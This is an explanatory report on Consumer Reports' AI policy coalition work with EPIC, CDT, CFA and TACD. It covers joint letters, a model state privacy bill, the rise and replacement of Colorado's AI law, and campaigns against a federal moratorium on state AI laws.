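# Consumer Reports' coalition work with civil society groups on AI policy

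## Who does Consumer Reports work with on AI, and what do they jointly ask for?

Consumer Reports (CR) is an American non-profit organisation, founded in 1936, that tests products, publishes the results and lobbies for consumer protection. It says that its members, who pay $39 a year, fund the testing and campaigns, and that its community numbers 5 million people. In recent years its policy staff have worked on artificial intelligence, particularly automated decision systems, which are software that makes or strongly influences decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a mortgage or a flat. This work includes state legislation, such as Colorado's AI law, and preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

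CR often works on AI policy with other groups, most frequently the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Consumer Federation of America (CFA). EPIC and CFA also belong to the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a standing alliance of American and European groups that CR helped start but is not currently a member of.

### The partners

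EPIC is a non-profit research and advocacy centre for privacy rights. It mostly brings legal drafting to an alliance, along with contacts abroad through TACD. EPIC says that support from individuals funds its work, but this claim comes from a donation appeal beneath its *The State Data Privacy Act* (2024), not from financial accounts.

CDT, also a non-profit, works on civil liberties and technology policy and focuses much of its attention on Congress. In the AI debate, it has particularly advocated for federal privacy law.

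The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) is an association of consumer groups, so its signature has the backing of other organisations, while Consumer Reports has individual members and a well-known testing operation behind it. CFA's public writing on AI ranges from tentative to blunt. In an undated article, it wrote that the solution was "not yet clear" and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, hold a public "town hall". A CFA blog post from October 2026 is titled *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*.

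TACD was founded in 1998 and has its office in Brussels. TACD's *Members* puts the network at 76 organisations, including CFA, EPIC, Public Citizen and the European umbrella group BEUC. Evidence about its funding is thin. The only source is an undated profile on a jobs site, PolitJobs' *TACD the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue*, which lists the Ford Foundation as one of TACD's funders.

### What a signature commits a group to

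The most common form of joint work is a letter to lawmakers or officials that several organisations sign and one or a few of them usually draft. Signing is a small commitment because a group agrees only to that text and can still send its own letter with different emphases, as CDT did on the same day as the joint letter to Congress described below. A missing name shows very little, since the group may have disagreed, been busy, or never seen the draft.

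Endorsing someone else's bill can take little new work. *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, from Senator Wyden's office, lists both CR and EPIC as backers of a bill that would require companies to carry out impact assessments, which are documented tests of a system's purpose, performance and risks. EPIC's supporting quotation still refers to the Act "of 2022", presumably because the senator's office carried it over from the previous version.

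Organisations that write a model bill assign named staff to it, choose the compromises themselves and then have to defend the text to legislators for years. Belonging to a standing alliance commits a group differently, because the alliance publishes positions under its own name and outsiders will read them as the members' view.

### What CR asks for on its own

Consumer Reports' *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations* is the best guide to what CR wants when it doesn't have to agree on a position with partners. It starts from the premise that existing laws already cover many of the harms from AI, and it recommends new rules to fill the gaps. Those existing laws include the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the civil rights statutes.

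Most of the proposed rules apply to "consequential" decisions, such as those about loans, rentals, promotions, insurance rates and utility bills. A company would have to disclose that an algorithmic tool is helping to make the decision. If it decided against the consumer, it would have to explain why, clearly enough for the consumer to tell whether the decision was based on wrong information, and include steps they could take to do better next time. CR would also prohibit companies from using tools for these decisions that are too complex for them to explain in specific and accurate terms.

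That last demand is arguably the most ambitious on the list. A lender with an accurate but opaque model would have to stop using it for lending, and could reasonably object that applicants would also lose out if the simpler replacement made more mistakes. CR's case is that people turned down because of an error in their file can't correct it unless they know it affected the decision.

CR wants independent third parties to test these tools for bias and accuracy before companies deploy them and regularly afterwards. Companies would also carry out their own impact assessments and change the product in response to what they find. CR acknowledges that auditors need clear, consistent standards and supervision by regulators. A legal duty to commission an audit does little good until those standards exist, because each auditor can choose its own. CR also asks for vetted public-interest researchers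 to have access, which would provide some check on the auditors.

The privacy proposals begin with data minimisation, the principle that a company may collect, use, keep and share only the data it reasonably needs to provide the service the consumer asked for. CR would ban companies from selling or sharing personal data that generative AI tools collect. It would also ban remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits) in publicly accessible spaces, including shops, with limited exceptions. It argues that consent is meaningless if people can refuse only by staying out of the shop.

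To strengthen enforcement, CR wants more money for the FTC and state regulators, and a private right of action, which would let individuals sue a company that breaks the law rather than wait for the government to do it. CR makes both requests because it thinks public enforcers have nowhere near the capacity to police algorithmic bias, and it presumably doesn't expect a bigger budget alone to close the gap. It also wants protection for whistleblowers, clearer liability for developers and deployers, and a limit on big technology companies using their AI models to favour their own products.

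### The October 2023 letter to Congress

CR, EPIC, CDT and CFA signed a joint letter to Congress dated 17 October 2023. Human Rights Watch joined 86 other human rights and civil rights groups in signing it, according to its news release *US* (2023). The signatories urged Congress to act on the risks that AI already creates for people's rights and for society, with particular attention to marginalised communities, and to involve civil society and affected communities in drafting any AI law.

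As Human Rights Watch reports them, the letter's demands concern priorities and procedure, while CR's own list consists mostly of duties for companies. The two don't conflict, but a legislator could satisfy the letter by holding good hearings without passing any of CR's rules. Such general demands are roughly what one should expect from a text that nearly ninety organisations had to accept. The emphasis on present harms is somewhat more specific, since it indicates where Congress should begin.

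On the same day, CDT made a more definite request in a separate letter to four leading members of a House committee that was about to hold a hearing on AI and data. The letter, *Consumer Privacy Should Be Featured at the Hearing* (2023), called comprehensive federal privacy legislation "a foundational pillar of AI governance". The reasoning, which is close to CR's on data minimisation, is that AI systems run on personal data, so limiting the data also limits the systems.

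### The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue

TACD's rules imply that it reaches its positions by consensus. Members work through policy committees. According to TACD's *How to join*, observers may attend meetings and give their views but "may not stop consensus policy decisions", which suggests that a full member can. TACD (2004) also used the phrase "consensus policy positions" in a submission to the US government. The membership rules still list committees that differ from today's, so current practice may be looser.

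CR's link with TACD is historical. Rhoda Karpatkin, president of CR when it was called Consumers Union, helped to launch TACD, according to the National Consumers League's *NCL mourns the passing of Rhoda Karpatkin*. She also sat on its steering committee, according to the American Council on Consumer Interests. Neither CR nor CDT is on the current member list, but CFA and EPIC have leadership roles. TACD announced that its newly elected steering committee would include CFA's chief executive, Susan Weinstock, and EPIC's Calli Schroeder. TACD's *Who's who* lists another EPIC lawyer, Maria Villegas Bravo, as American co-chair of the digital policy committee. The positions below are TACD's, so they are relevant to two of CR's partners but are not evidence of what CR thinks.

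The fullest of them is a resolution of 23 May 2023. TACD (2023) asked for outright bans, or indefinite moratoriums, on seven uses of AI:

- emotion recognition
- facial analysis in publicly accessible spaces
- systems that distort a person's behaviour below the level of awareness and cause harm
- systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities in a harmful way
- social scoring
- biometric categorisation
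- predictive policing

High-risk systems outside the list would need a third-party audit before reaching the market, including a public assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. People would have the right to object to an important automated decision and have a human review it, and the right to seek redress as a group.

TACD's positions overlap heavily with CR's, especially on independent testing, explanations and data minimisation. TACD goes further on prohibitions, since CR's main proposals contain only one comparable ban, on remote biometric identification. Human review is also more prominent in TACD's resolution than in CR's summary of its own proposals.

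TACD's evidence is uneven. It cites the documented harm of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a government system wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and drove some into bankruptcy. It also cites a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which facial recognition software was up to 100 times more likely to produce a false match for a non-white person than for a white one. But its examples from Airbnb and Spotify are patents, which show only that the companies thought of something.

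TACD followed the resolution with a letter to President Biden on 20 June 2023, a few months into the boom in generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Schroeder signed it with Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council. TACD (2023) asked the administration to enforce existing law against harmful uses, be cautious about generative AI in the public sector and support new legislation where the law fell short. It also wanted clearly harmful uses banned outright. Its concerns included personal data that nobody can remove from a trained model, market concentration, and the systems' use of water and electricity.

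The letter closed by asking that the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for talks between the EU and the US, not undermine binding standards once they exist. This is a long-standing concern of TACD's. Trade agreements can forbid governments to demand a company's source code or restrict cross-border data flows. If a country signs such an agreement and later passes a law that lets regulators inspect algorithms, a company or a trading partner can challenge the law as a breach. World Trade Organization members were discussing rules of this type in their e-commerce talks until October 2023, when the US government withdrew its support for them.

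TACD takes credit for the change in its *Activity Report 2023-2024*, saying that the network "successfully influenced" the administration. It may well have helped, but organisations use activity reports to make the case for themselves, and other groups were pressing for the same thing. In a statement on its site welcoming the decision, TACD itself presents it as the view of consumer and digital rights organisations "across the globe".

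On 14 November 2025, TACD's *Streamlining or Deregulation?* (2025) criticized the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission plan to simplify EU digital rules, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. TACD feared that the plan would narrow the definition of personal data, let companies track people without cookie consent and let developers train AI on personal data without asking. It called on the Commission to reaffirm its commitment to rights-based rules, halt any revision that would weaken them, keep policymaking transparent and focus on enforcement.

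TACD was objecting to a draft. The Commission published the proposals five days later, according to EDRi's *Commission's Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025). TACD's fear about AI training turned out to be well founded. According to EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the EU's advisory body for employers, unions and civil society, the proposal states that AI training can be a "legitimate interest" under the GDPR. A company can use personal data without consent on this ground if the interests of the person concerned do not outweigh the company's own. The proposal also changes the definition of personal data, though the EESC says this brings the text into line with existing case law.

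The Commission argues that simpler rules will make Europe more competitive and AI easier to develop there. TACD replied that they would mainly benefit American and Chinese developers and data brokers from outside the EU.

### The model State Data Privacy Act

The most detailed document CR has written with a partner is a model law for American states, which it released with EPIC on 24 September 2024. In *The State Data Privacy Act*, Fitzgerald, Oates and colleagues (2024) rewrote Connecticut's privacy law, although they thought the original had far too many loopholes. EPIC explained in a blog post of the same name that many lawmakers had said they would sooner strengthen a law they knew than adopt a new framework, and that Connecticut's was the one industry kept recommending. CDT, the consumer group PIRG and Public Knowledge endorsed the model at once, and CFA and four others had joined them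 by the April 2025 revision.

The bill centres on data minimisation. Under section 6, a business may collect, use and share personal data only as "reasonably necessary" to provide a product or service the consumer has requested, or to send a communication the consumer would expect. For sensitive data, such as health information, precise location or anything about a minor, the standard is "strictly necessary", and the bill forbids selling it. By contrast, Connecticut's approach lets companies do most things they disclose in a privacy policy. The drafters compromised on advertising. A shop may still use its own non-sensitive data to advertise to its customers, and may show them adverts on other websites for products they looked at, unless they opt out.

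The model offers modest protection against automated decisions. Section 4 lets a consumer opt out of profiling "in furtherance of solely automated decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects". Profiling covers any use of personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's finances, health, reliability or movements, and the significant decisions include those on lending, housing, insurance, education, jobs and health care. The word "solely" could limit this right considerably. If a clerk at a utility company glances at a risk score before refusing someone service, the company can argue that a human made the decision and the right to opt out doesn't apply.

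The exemptions in section 3 narrow the right further. The Act counts decisions about jobs as significant, but it doesn't cover data about job applicants and employees that a company collects and uses in that context. It also exempts data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy statute, and uses of credit and background reports that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, which presumably excludes a good part of lending and some tenant screening. Consumers also have to opt out of profiling company by company, whereas they can use a browser signal to refuse targeted advertising and data sales everywhere at once.

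Section 4 also prohibits using personal data in a way that discriminates by race, sex, disability or other protected traits, whether or not a human takes part in the decision. Companies may still process such data to test their own systems for bias. Section 8 requires a company to carry out a data protection assessment before it starts any profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact, or financial, physical or reputational injury. The company then has 30 days to send a report to the state attorney general, and must publish a summary.

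The company does this assessment itself, whereas CR's AI recommendations call for outside testers. The consumer rights in section 4 do not include an explanation of an adverse decision or a human review of it. The text is not a reliable guide to CR's position on AI, because it is a privacy bill and its drafters say they would have written a different one if the choice were entirely theirs. CR had earlier written a model privacy act that, by CR's description, prohibits privacy-invasive behaviour instead of asking consumers to opt in or out.

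The drafters kept a limited private right of action. An injured consumer could sue for at least $5,000 per violation, unless the defendant is a small business. To qualify as one, a company must have average annual revenue of no more than $40 million, hold data on no more than 200,000 people (not counting data used for billing and similar purposes), and earn nothing from passing data on. For other companies, a violation that affected 10,000 customers could cost $50 million before any punitive damages. Businesses would surely fight this clause hardest. The drafters respond that attorneys general lack the staff to bring enough cases, so some companies will risk breaking the law.

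CR has kept promoting the model, both in its statement of privacy positions (Consumer Reports, 2025) and in a July 2026 handout for state lawmakers (Consumer Reports, 2026). In the handout, CR also notes that a growing number of states "simply prohibit harmful business practices by default".

### Surveillance pricing

Surveillance pricing is one practice that CR wants prohibited in this way. It means using personal data, such as a search history or guesses about somebody's income, health or family, to set that person's price or discount. On 21 September 2026 Consumer Reports (2026) submitted testimony to Seattle's city council in favour of the Fair Pricing and Transparency Act, which would ban the practice in grocery sales. CR called the bill a starting point for wider prohibitions and urged the council not to add loopholes. CFA took the same side in May 2026, when it supported a California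 bill on surveillance pricing.

A strict reading of data minimisation might already rule out much of this, since a grocer doesn't need a customer's search history to sell them milk. But the model State Data Privacy Act lets companies offer different prices through a genuine, voluntary loyalty scheme, which they could easily use to tailor discounts to individuals. A legislator who wanted to stop that would need a separate rule.

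## What did the groups seek in Colorado's AI law, and what became of it?

In May 2024 Colorado adopted Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive US state law on the use of AI in decisions about people. CR and its partners tried first to strengthen it and then to stop the legislature from weakening or delaying it. The law never took effect. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower one, which keeps several rights for individuals but drops the duty to test systems for bias.

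### What the 2024 law required

The law applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision about someone's access to education, work, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. According to Consumer Reports, companies that made or used these systems had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give business customers information about the tools and warn them and the state attorney general of any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination. Businesses using the tools also needed a risk management policy and a detailed impact assessment, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

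Under Colorado's AI law, a Denver employer that used software to score applicants for a bookkeeping job would have had to tell an applicant in advance about the software's purpose, the nature of the decision and her right to opt out of profiling. If it rejected her because of a low score, it would have had to explain the principal reasons. If the software had relied on a nonexistent two-year gap in her work history, she could have corrected the record and appealed to a human. If the employer ignored these requirements, she couldn't have sued under the law, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

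CR and CDT welcomed the bill in a joint statement when it passed. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, called it "an important foundation" and said that enforcement and some loopholes still needed work. CDT's Matt Scherer praised the sponsors for listening to worker and consumer advocates before bringing the bill to the floor.

CR was more critical in its own statement after Governor Jared Polis signed the bill. It objected that the law exempted AI performing a "narrow procedural task" without defining the term. The bookkeeper's prospective employer might have argued that screening CVs was such a task and that she therefore had none of the rights above. CR also wanted stronger enforcement, and it considered the trade secret protection too broad because a company could use it to hide evidence of discrimination. It asked the legislature to fix these problems before the law took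 effect in February 2026.

### The December 2024 letter

Thirteen organisations set out their demands in a joint letter to legislators and the state's AI task force in December 2024. CR, CDT, CFA and EPIC signed it, along with the Center for American Progress, the American Association of People with Disabilities and TechEquity Action. The six Colorado signatories included the state's ACLU and three labour groups: the state AFL-CIO, a teachers' union and a Teamsters local.

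The text, which the Consumer Federation of America has on its website, begins with what the groups wanted to keep: the broad definition of covered systems, notice to consumers, impact assessments, the rights to an explanation and a human appeal, and the attorney general's power to write rules. They also wanted legislators to:

- ban the sale or use of discriminatory decision systems
- make companies tell people what a system measures and how, and give explanations they can act on
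- extend impact assessments to whether a system works, and to the risk of breaking consumer protection, labour and other laws
- close loopholes and remove "unnecessary and overbroad rebuttable presumptions and affirmative defenses"
- let consumers and local district attorneys go to court

Under this law's rebuttable presumption, a company would have counted as having taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. An affirmative defence let a company escape liability by proving certain facts, such as that it had found and fixed the violation itself.

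The groups gave their reasons in a set of slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. Their main worry was that people rarely know when a company has used an automated system on them. If a company can decide for itself that the law doesn't cover its software, it won't disclose the software, and nobody outside the company will be able to challenge that decision. The groups therefore opposed narrowing the law to systems that were the "controlling factor" in a decision.

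New York City's ordinance on AI in hiring took a similar approach, applying only to tools that replace or dominate human judgement. An employer can say that the score was only one factor, even if its managers simply follow it. The slides cite a study by academic and public interest researchers who found that companies had almost totally ignored the ordinance. This is good evidence that a narrow definition is risky, but the groups acknowledged that New York's enforcement was also weak, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

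The groups objected that the law created only a duty of care to avoid discrimination, whereas civil rights law generally prohibits discrimination no matter how careful a company has been. They thought the standard for software should be stricter, not laxer, because one biased system can affect thousands or millions of people.

They also proposed wording that would require the upfront notice to explain which personal characteristics the system measures, how it measures them and why they matter to the decision. After a rejection, the company would have to tell people what they could do to get a different result, as Minnesota's privacy law requires for profiling. The groups said a company that couldn't explain its system this way shouldn't use it, which is close to CR's own recommendation against tools too complex to explain.

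The groups wanted to narrow the right to cure (a chance to fix a violation and avoid a penalty) to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that the company could not have discovered through reasonable diligence. They also objected to an exception that let companies refuse an appeal when it was "not in the best interest of the consumer".

Labour and consumer groups had opposed the original bill, and they saw many of the provisions that companies disliked as compromises. The first version let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary". After the groups called that a red line, the sponsors limited the exemption to trade secrets and required companies to tell consumers when they relied on it. The slides also warn industry that if it reopens this compromise, the groups will push to remove the exemption altogether.

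### Industry's objections

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, wrote to the task force asking for the opposite. Its letter, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205*, is dated 17 December 2025, probably a mistake for 2024, since it cites recent press coverage of the groups' request to close loopholes. The association argued that nobody could define AI rigorously without regulating all consumer software, and that start-ups with no plausible effect on civil rights would face heavy obligations. It thought existing civil rights law covered algorithms, and wanted the legislature to fill any gaps sector by sector. At a minimum, it wanted the legislature to delay the law.

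The groups had a fairly good answer to the point about definitions. Most of the law's duties depended on the definition of a "high-risk" system. The term "artificial intelligence system" by itself mattered only for a separate rule about telling people when they were dealing with AI. A start-up whose product had no part in decisions about jobs or loans would have had little to do to comply with the law.

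Chamber of Progress also argued that the law would treat online discrimination more strictly than offline discrimination. This is partly right, because a manager who rejects people on instinct doesn't have to write an impact assessment. The groups' point about scale is a reason to treat them differently, but it doesn't settle how much paperwork is worthwhile.

State officials had doubts about the law too. Polis had signed the bill with "reservations", and in May 2025 the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told a Senate committee that proposed amendments did not deal with the law's "unintended and problematic consequences" (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). He recommended delaying the law if legislators couldn't fix the problems before the session ended. The amendments failed.

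### The July 2025 brief

By July 2025 the groups were mostly defending the existing law. CR, CDT, the Colorado AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado and the workers' rights group Towards Justice gave legislators a two-page Consumer Reports brief, *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law*. They asked legislators to reject any delay, involve consumer and labour advocates in any changes, and keep those changes narrow. They accused technology companies and venture capital firms of repeatedly changing their demands while lobbying Congress for a ten-year block on such state laws.

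The groups had scaled back several of their demands. They no longer sought a ban on discriminatory systems or asked to let district attorneys sue. In 2024 they had also asked for consumers to be able to sue, but now they asked for either a private right of action or more money for the attorney general. They still wanted to remove the rebuttable presumption, close the "narrow procedural task" loophole and extend testing to consumer, labour and privacy law.

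The groups' position changed most clearly on the affirmative defence. In the letter they wanted to end overbroad defences, but in the brief they listed the defence for companies that find and cure their own violations among the ways the law "minimizes the burdens on Colorado businesses". The same list includes the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce the law, which the 2024 coalition had wanted to abolish, and the exemption from risk assessments for businesses with fewer than 50 employees, which it had considered too broad.

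The groups did not explain the change in the brief. Presumably they were answering the complaint that the law was too onerous, and its concessions were useful evidence that it was not. They may well have disliked those concessions as much as before, but a legislator who read the brief could reasonably conclude that the groups were willing to accept them.

On cost, the groups pointed out that developers had to supply all the information a business needed to comply, and that companies would have had nearly two years to prepare. In the 2024 slides, they had also argued that their proposed notices called only for information that vendors routinely give prospective clients. That is a decent reply to the objection that the information doesn't exist, but a small company would still need staff to handle corrections and appeals.

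The brief also cites a nationally representative survey of more than 2,000 adults that CR conducted in May 2024. "Overwhelming majorities" wanted explanations of AI-driven hiring decisions and a right to correct the information behind them. The brief omits the survey questions and the percentages. The result is plausible, but people tend to favour a new right when nobody mentions its drawbacks, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would weigh the trade-off legislators faced.

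### Delay and replacement

Legislators considered competing bills in a special session in August 2025. One, the AI Sunshine Act, came from Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2024 law. According to EPIC, public interest and labour groups negotiated the bill with the state's schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses. EPIC testified for it and against a rival bill, which EPIC said would merely restate existing law.

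The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, opposed the Sunshine Act as drafted and asked for a delay until at least 2027. It objected that a requirement to disclose the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision was probably not technologically feasible. It raised much the same objection to the rights to access and correct data, and warned of "unsustainable" costs for small businesses but gave no figures. Ranking the factors behind a score is routine for a simple credit model but much harder for a large language model, so the feasibility objection is stronger for large language models.

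The association was pleased that the draft removed impact assessments and included no new private right of action. If the bill still lacked the assessments when EPIC testified, EPIC was supporting it even though EPIC and 12 other groups had asked eight months earlier to keep them.

No compromise passed, and the legislature only delayed the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026. Before then, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. A magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that Weiser had confirmed he would not enforce the original law that summer while its replacement was pending.

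The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, came out of a working group that Polis had set up. The bill's supporters told a Senate committee that the rewrite had taken six months and hundreds of hours, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado Legislature Kicks Off CAIA Rewrite Race* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the bill, shows that it was introduced on 1 May, that the final Senate vote on 12 May was 34 to 1, and that Polis signed it two days later.

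### What survived in the 2026 Act

The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the bookkeeper's employer must still tell her that it is using such technology, but a prominent link near the application form is enough. The notice must include instructions for finding out more, but it need not state the tool's purpose.

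If the employer rejects her, it has 30 days to give her a plain-language description of the decision and the role the software played. She can then ask for the software's name and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The Act does not expressly entitle her to the principal reasons for the rejection. Unless the attorney general's rules add that right, she may learn that a low score counted against her but not why it was low.

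She can correct the false gap in her work history, but the Act does not require the employer to correct the score. Her best chance is therefore human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must consider the underlying evidence rather than default to the software's output. But the employer owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with thousands of applicants will probably argue that reviewing her case isn't commercially reasonable.

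| What the groups had sought | What the 2026 Act provides |
|---|---|
| A broad definition of covered systems | Covers any output that is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| An end to the vague "narrow procedural task" exemption | Exempts only tasks that neither generate a prediction or inference about the consumer nor materially influence the decision |
| Wider impact assessments | No impact assessments |
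| A ban on discriminatory systems | No new ban, but existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| No rebuttable presumption or overbroad defences | Neither remains, and compliance with the Act is no defence under other laws |
| A narrower trade secret exemption, or none | Companies may withhold trade secrets but must tell the consumer |
| Lawsuits by consumers and district attorneys | Enforcement by the attorney general only |

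The groups did better on definitions than they might have feared. The threshold is far from the "controlling factor" test they had opposed, and the revised procedural exemption would not cover software that ranks CVs. The rebuttable presumption is gone, but this is a smaller victory than it looks because the duty of reasonable care was removed too.

Without impact assessments, evidence of bias will be harder to find. An applicant who suspects discrimination can still sue under existing state law, and the Act confirms that both the employer and the developer may be liable, each according to its share of the fault. It also voids contract terms that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination onto the other. But the applicant would have to build the case herself from disclosures that may not show how the software treated other people.

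Industry got some of the sector-specific treatment it wanted. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with the Act in their insurance business. Health care organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA are largely exempt, except when they make employment decisions. The Act no longer covers decisions about legal services.

Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, though he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. For the first year, the legislature gave his department $46,190, on the assumption that the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week, to cover employers, lenders and landlords across the state. The groups had asked in 2025 for either private lawsuits or enforcement resources, and they got little of the second.

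EPIC wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill repealed significant parts of the original. CR had welcomed the 2024 law both when it passed and when Polis signed it. CR may have commented on the 2026 Act too, but no statement is readily available.

### The 2026 rulemaking

The Act leaves much of the detail to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, so the debate moved to his rulemaking. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, filed their comments, *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), on 13 July, before there were draft rules. They supported the definition of "materially influence" and asked for a broad reading of "consequential decision". Their examples included layoff rankings, driver risk scores and limits on medical care. They also wanted the rules to make clear that a company can't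 escape the Act by having ChatGPT produce the score.

The groups' most useful request for the bookkeeper was that companies disclose the specific personal data behind a decision, because she can't correct errors in data she can't see. They also pointed the attorney general to CR's AI policy recommendations as a model, so the submission included CR's ideas although CR was not one of its authors.

Some of the requests would be hard to grant. The three groups proposed defining "adverse outcome" by what the consumer perceives as adverse, but the Act already defines the term by the decision's effect, such as the denial of a job or a material reduction in pay. They also wanted the upfront notice to cover the weight given to each personal characteristic and the data used to train the system, though a company could object that the Act requires much less.

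The attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August. They included standards for when AI materially influences a decision, what companies must disclose afterwards and what counts as meaningful human review, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the public hearing was on 26 October.

EPIC, CFA and Fairplay filed further comments on the day of the hearing. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but said companies could use some provisions to evade their responsibilities. Its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that "many of the draft rules" would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

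Business groups complained that the rules went too far and would arrive too late. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions exceeded the Act and that companies should have at least 12 months after publication to comply. The attorney general's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber replied, correctly, that such a statement isn't binding. Consumer groups have as much reason to worry about the statement, because it might not cover an employer that merely neglected to set up human review.

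It is unclear whether CR filed its own comments. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited submissions from any member of the public, so CR could have filed separately from its partners.

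## How did the groups oppose federal limits on state AI laws, and which letters did Consumer Reports sign?

CR, CFA, EPIC and CDT all opposed 2025 attempts to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, including Colorado's, but they often signed different letters. Of the seven main coalition letters between May 2025 and June 2026, CR signed two, both led by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and its allies. CFA signed all seven, and EPIC and CDT signed four each.

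### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws governing AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted generally applicable laws, which cover everyone whether or not they use AI. AI law researcher Charlie Bullock wrote that the moratorium would have replaced the laws it blocked with "essentially nothing" (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The House narrowly passed the bill on 22 May.

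CFA, EPIC and CDT signed a 19 May letter that the advocacy group Demand Progress had organised against the moratorium. In the copy on the National Consumer Law Center's website, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the signatories called the provision "total immunity" for companies, even those that deliberately designed harmful algorithms. This was an exaggeration, since people could still have sued under tort or anti-discrimination law. Their better argument, close to the one the groups had made in Colorado, was that state regulators would struggle to enforce even these general laws without disclosure rules.

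The Senate's version effectively made states accept the moratorium to get money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections. The same three groups and their allies called this "budgetary blackmail" in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), dated 25 June.

Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then released a compromise in the last hours of negotiation. It shortened the term to five years, offered states a share of $500 million and exempted some laws, including those on child safety. But the exemptions applied only to laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On 30 June, CR and CFA joined more than 130 organisations in a letter opposing the compromise. Common Sense Media led the letter with Encode AI, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

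They argued that a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design, so the exemption would fail where states needed it. They cited Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI copies of their voices and likenesses. They also pointed out that states with AI laws and healthy budgets would probably turn the money down and keep enforcing those laws. The compromise would then have left in place much of the patchwork of state laws it was supposed to remove.

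The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. The margin probably overstates how strong the opposition was, because at least one of the two senators who wrote the compromise must have voted for removal. The four groups also can't claim sole credit for the result, since 17 Republican governors and 260 state legislators had opposed the moratorium too.

### What Consumer Reports did in its own name

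Consumer Reports opposed the moratorium as soon as the House committee published it. In its first statement, it said the ban would stop states from addressing harms as different as fake intimate images and market manipulation. The ban would also stop them from requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human.

Consumer Reports' main complaint, which it repeated after the Senate vote, was that Congress wanted to remove protections without providing others. It said Congress should learn from state laws and complement them in future federal legislation. CR's complaint was somewhat narrower than the objection in the July 2025 letter from Demand Progress' sister organisation, whose signatories said there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". A federal law with strong protections could address at least part of CR's complaint.

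CR also helped coordinate a petition with Common Sense Media, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen. It had more than 60,000 signatures by 17 June, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). CR separately reported that nearly 80,000 people had emailed lawmakers in response to a petition it launched. The two totals may include many of the same people, so adding them could count those people twice.

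Common Sense Media supported the campaign with a poll in which more than four in five voters agreed that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The wording encouraged agreement and included no argument for a national standard.

The same month the House passed the bill, Justin Brookman, CR's director of technology policy, testified at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The subject was useful to CR's case against the moratorium, though the hearing wasn't about it. In announcing his testimony, CR noted that most states had already passed laws on intimate deepfakes and more than 20 had passed laws on election deepfakes.

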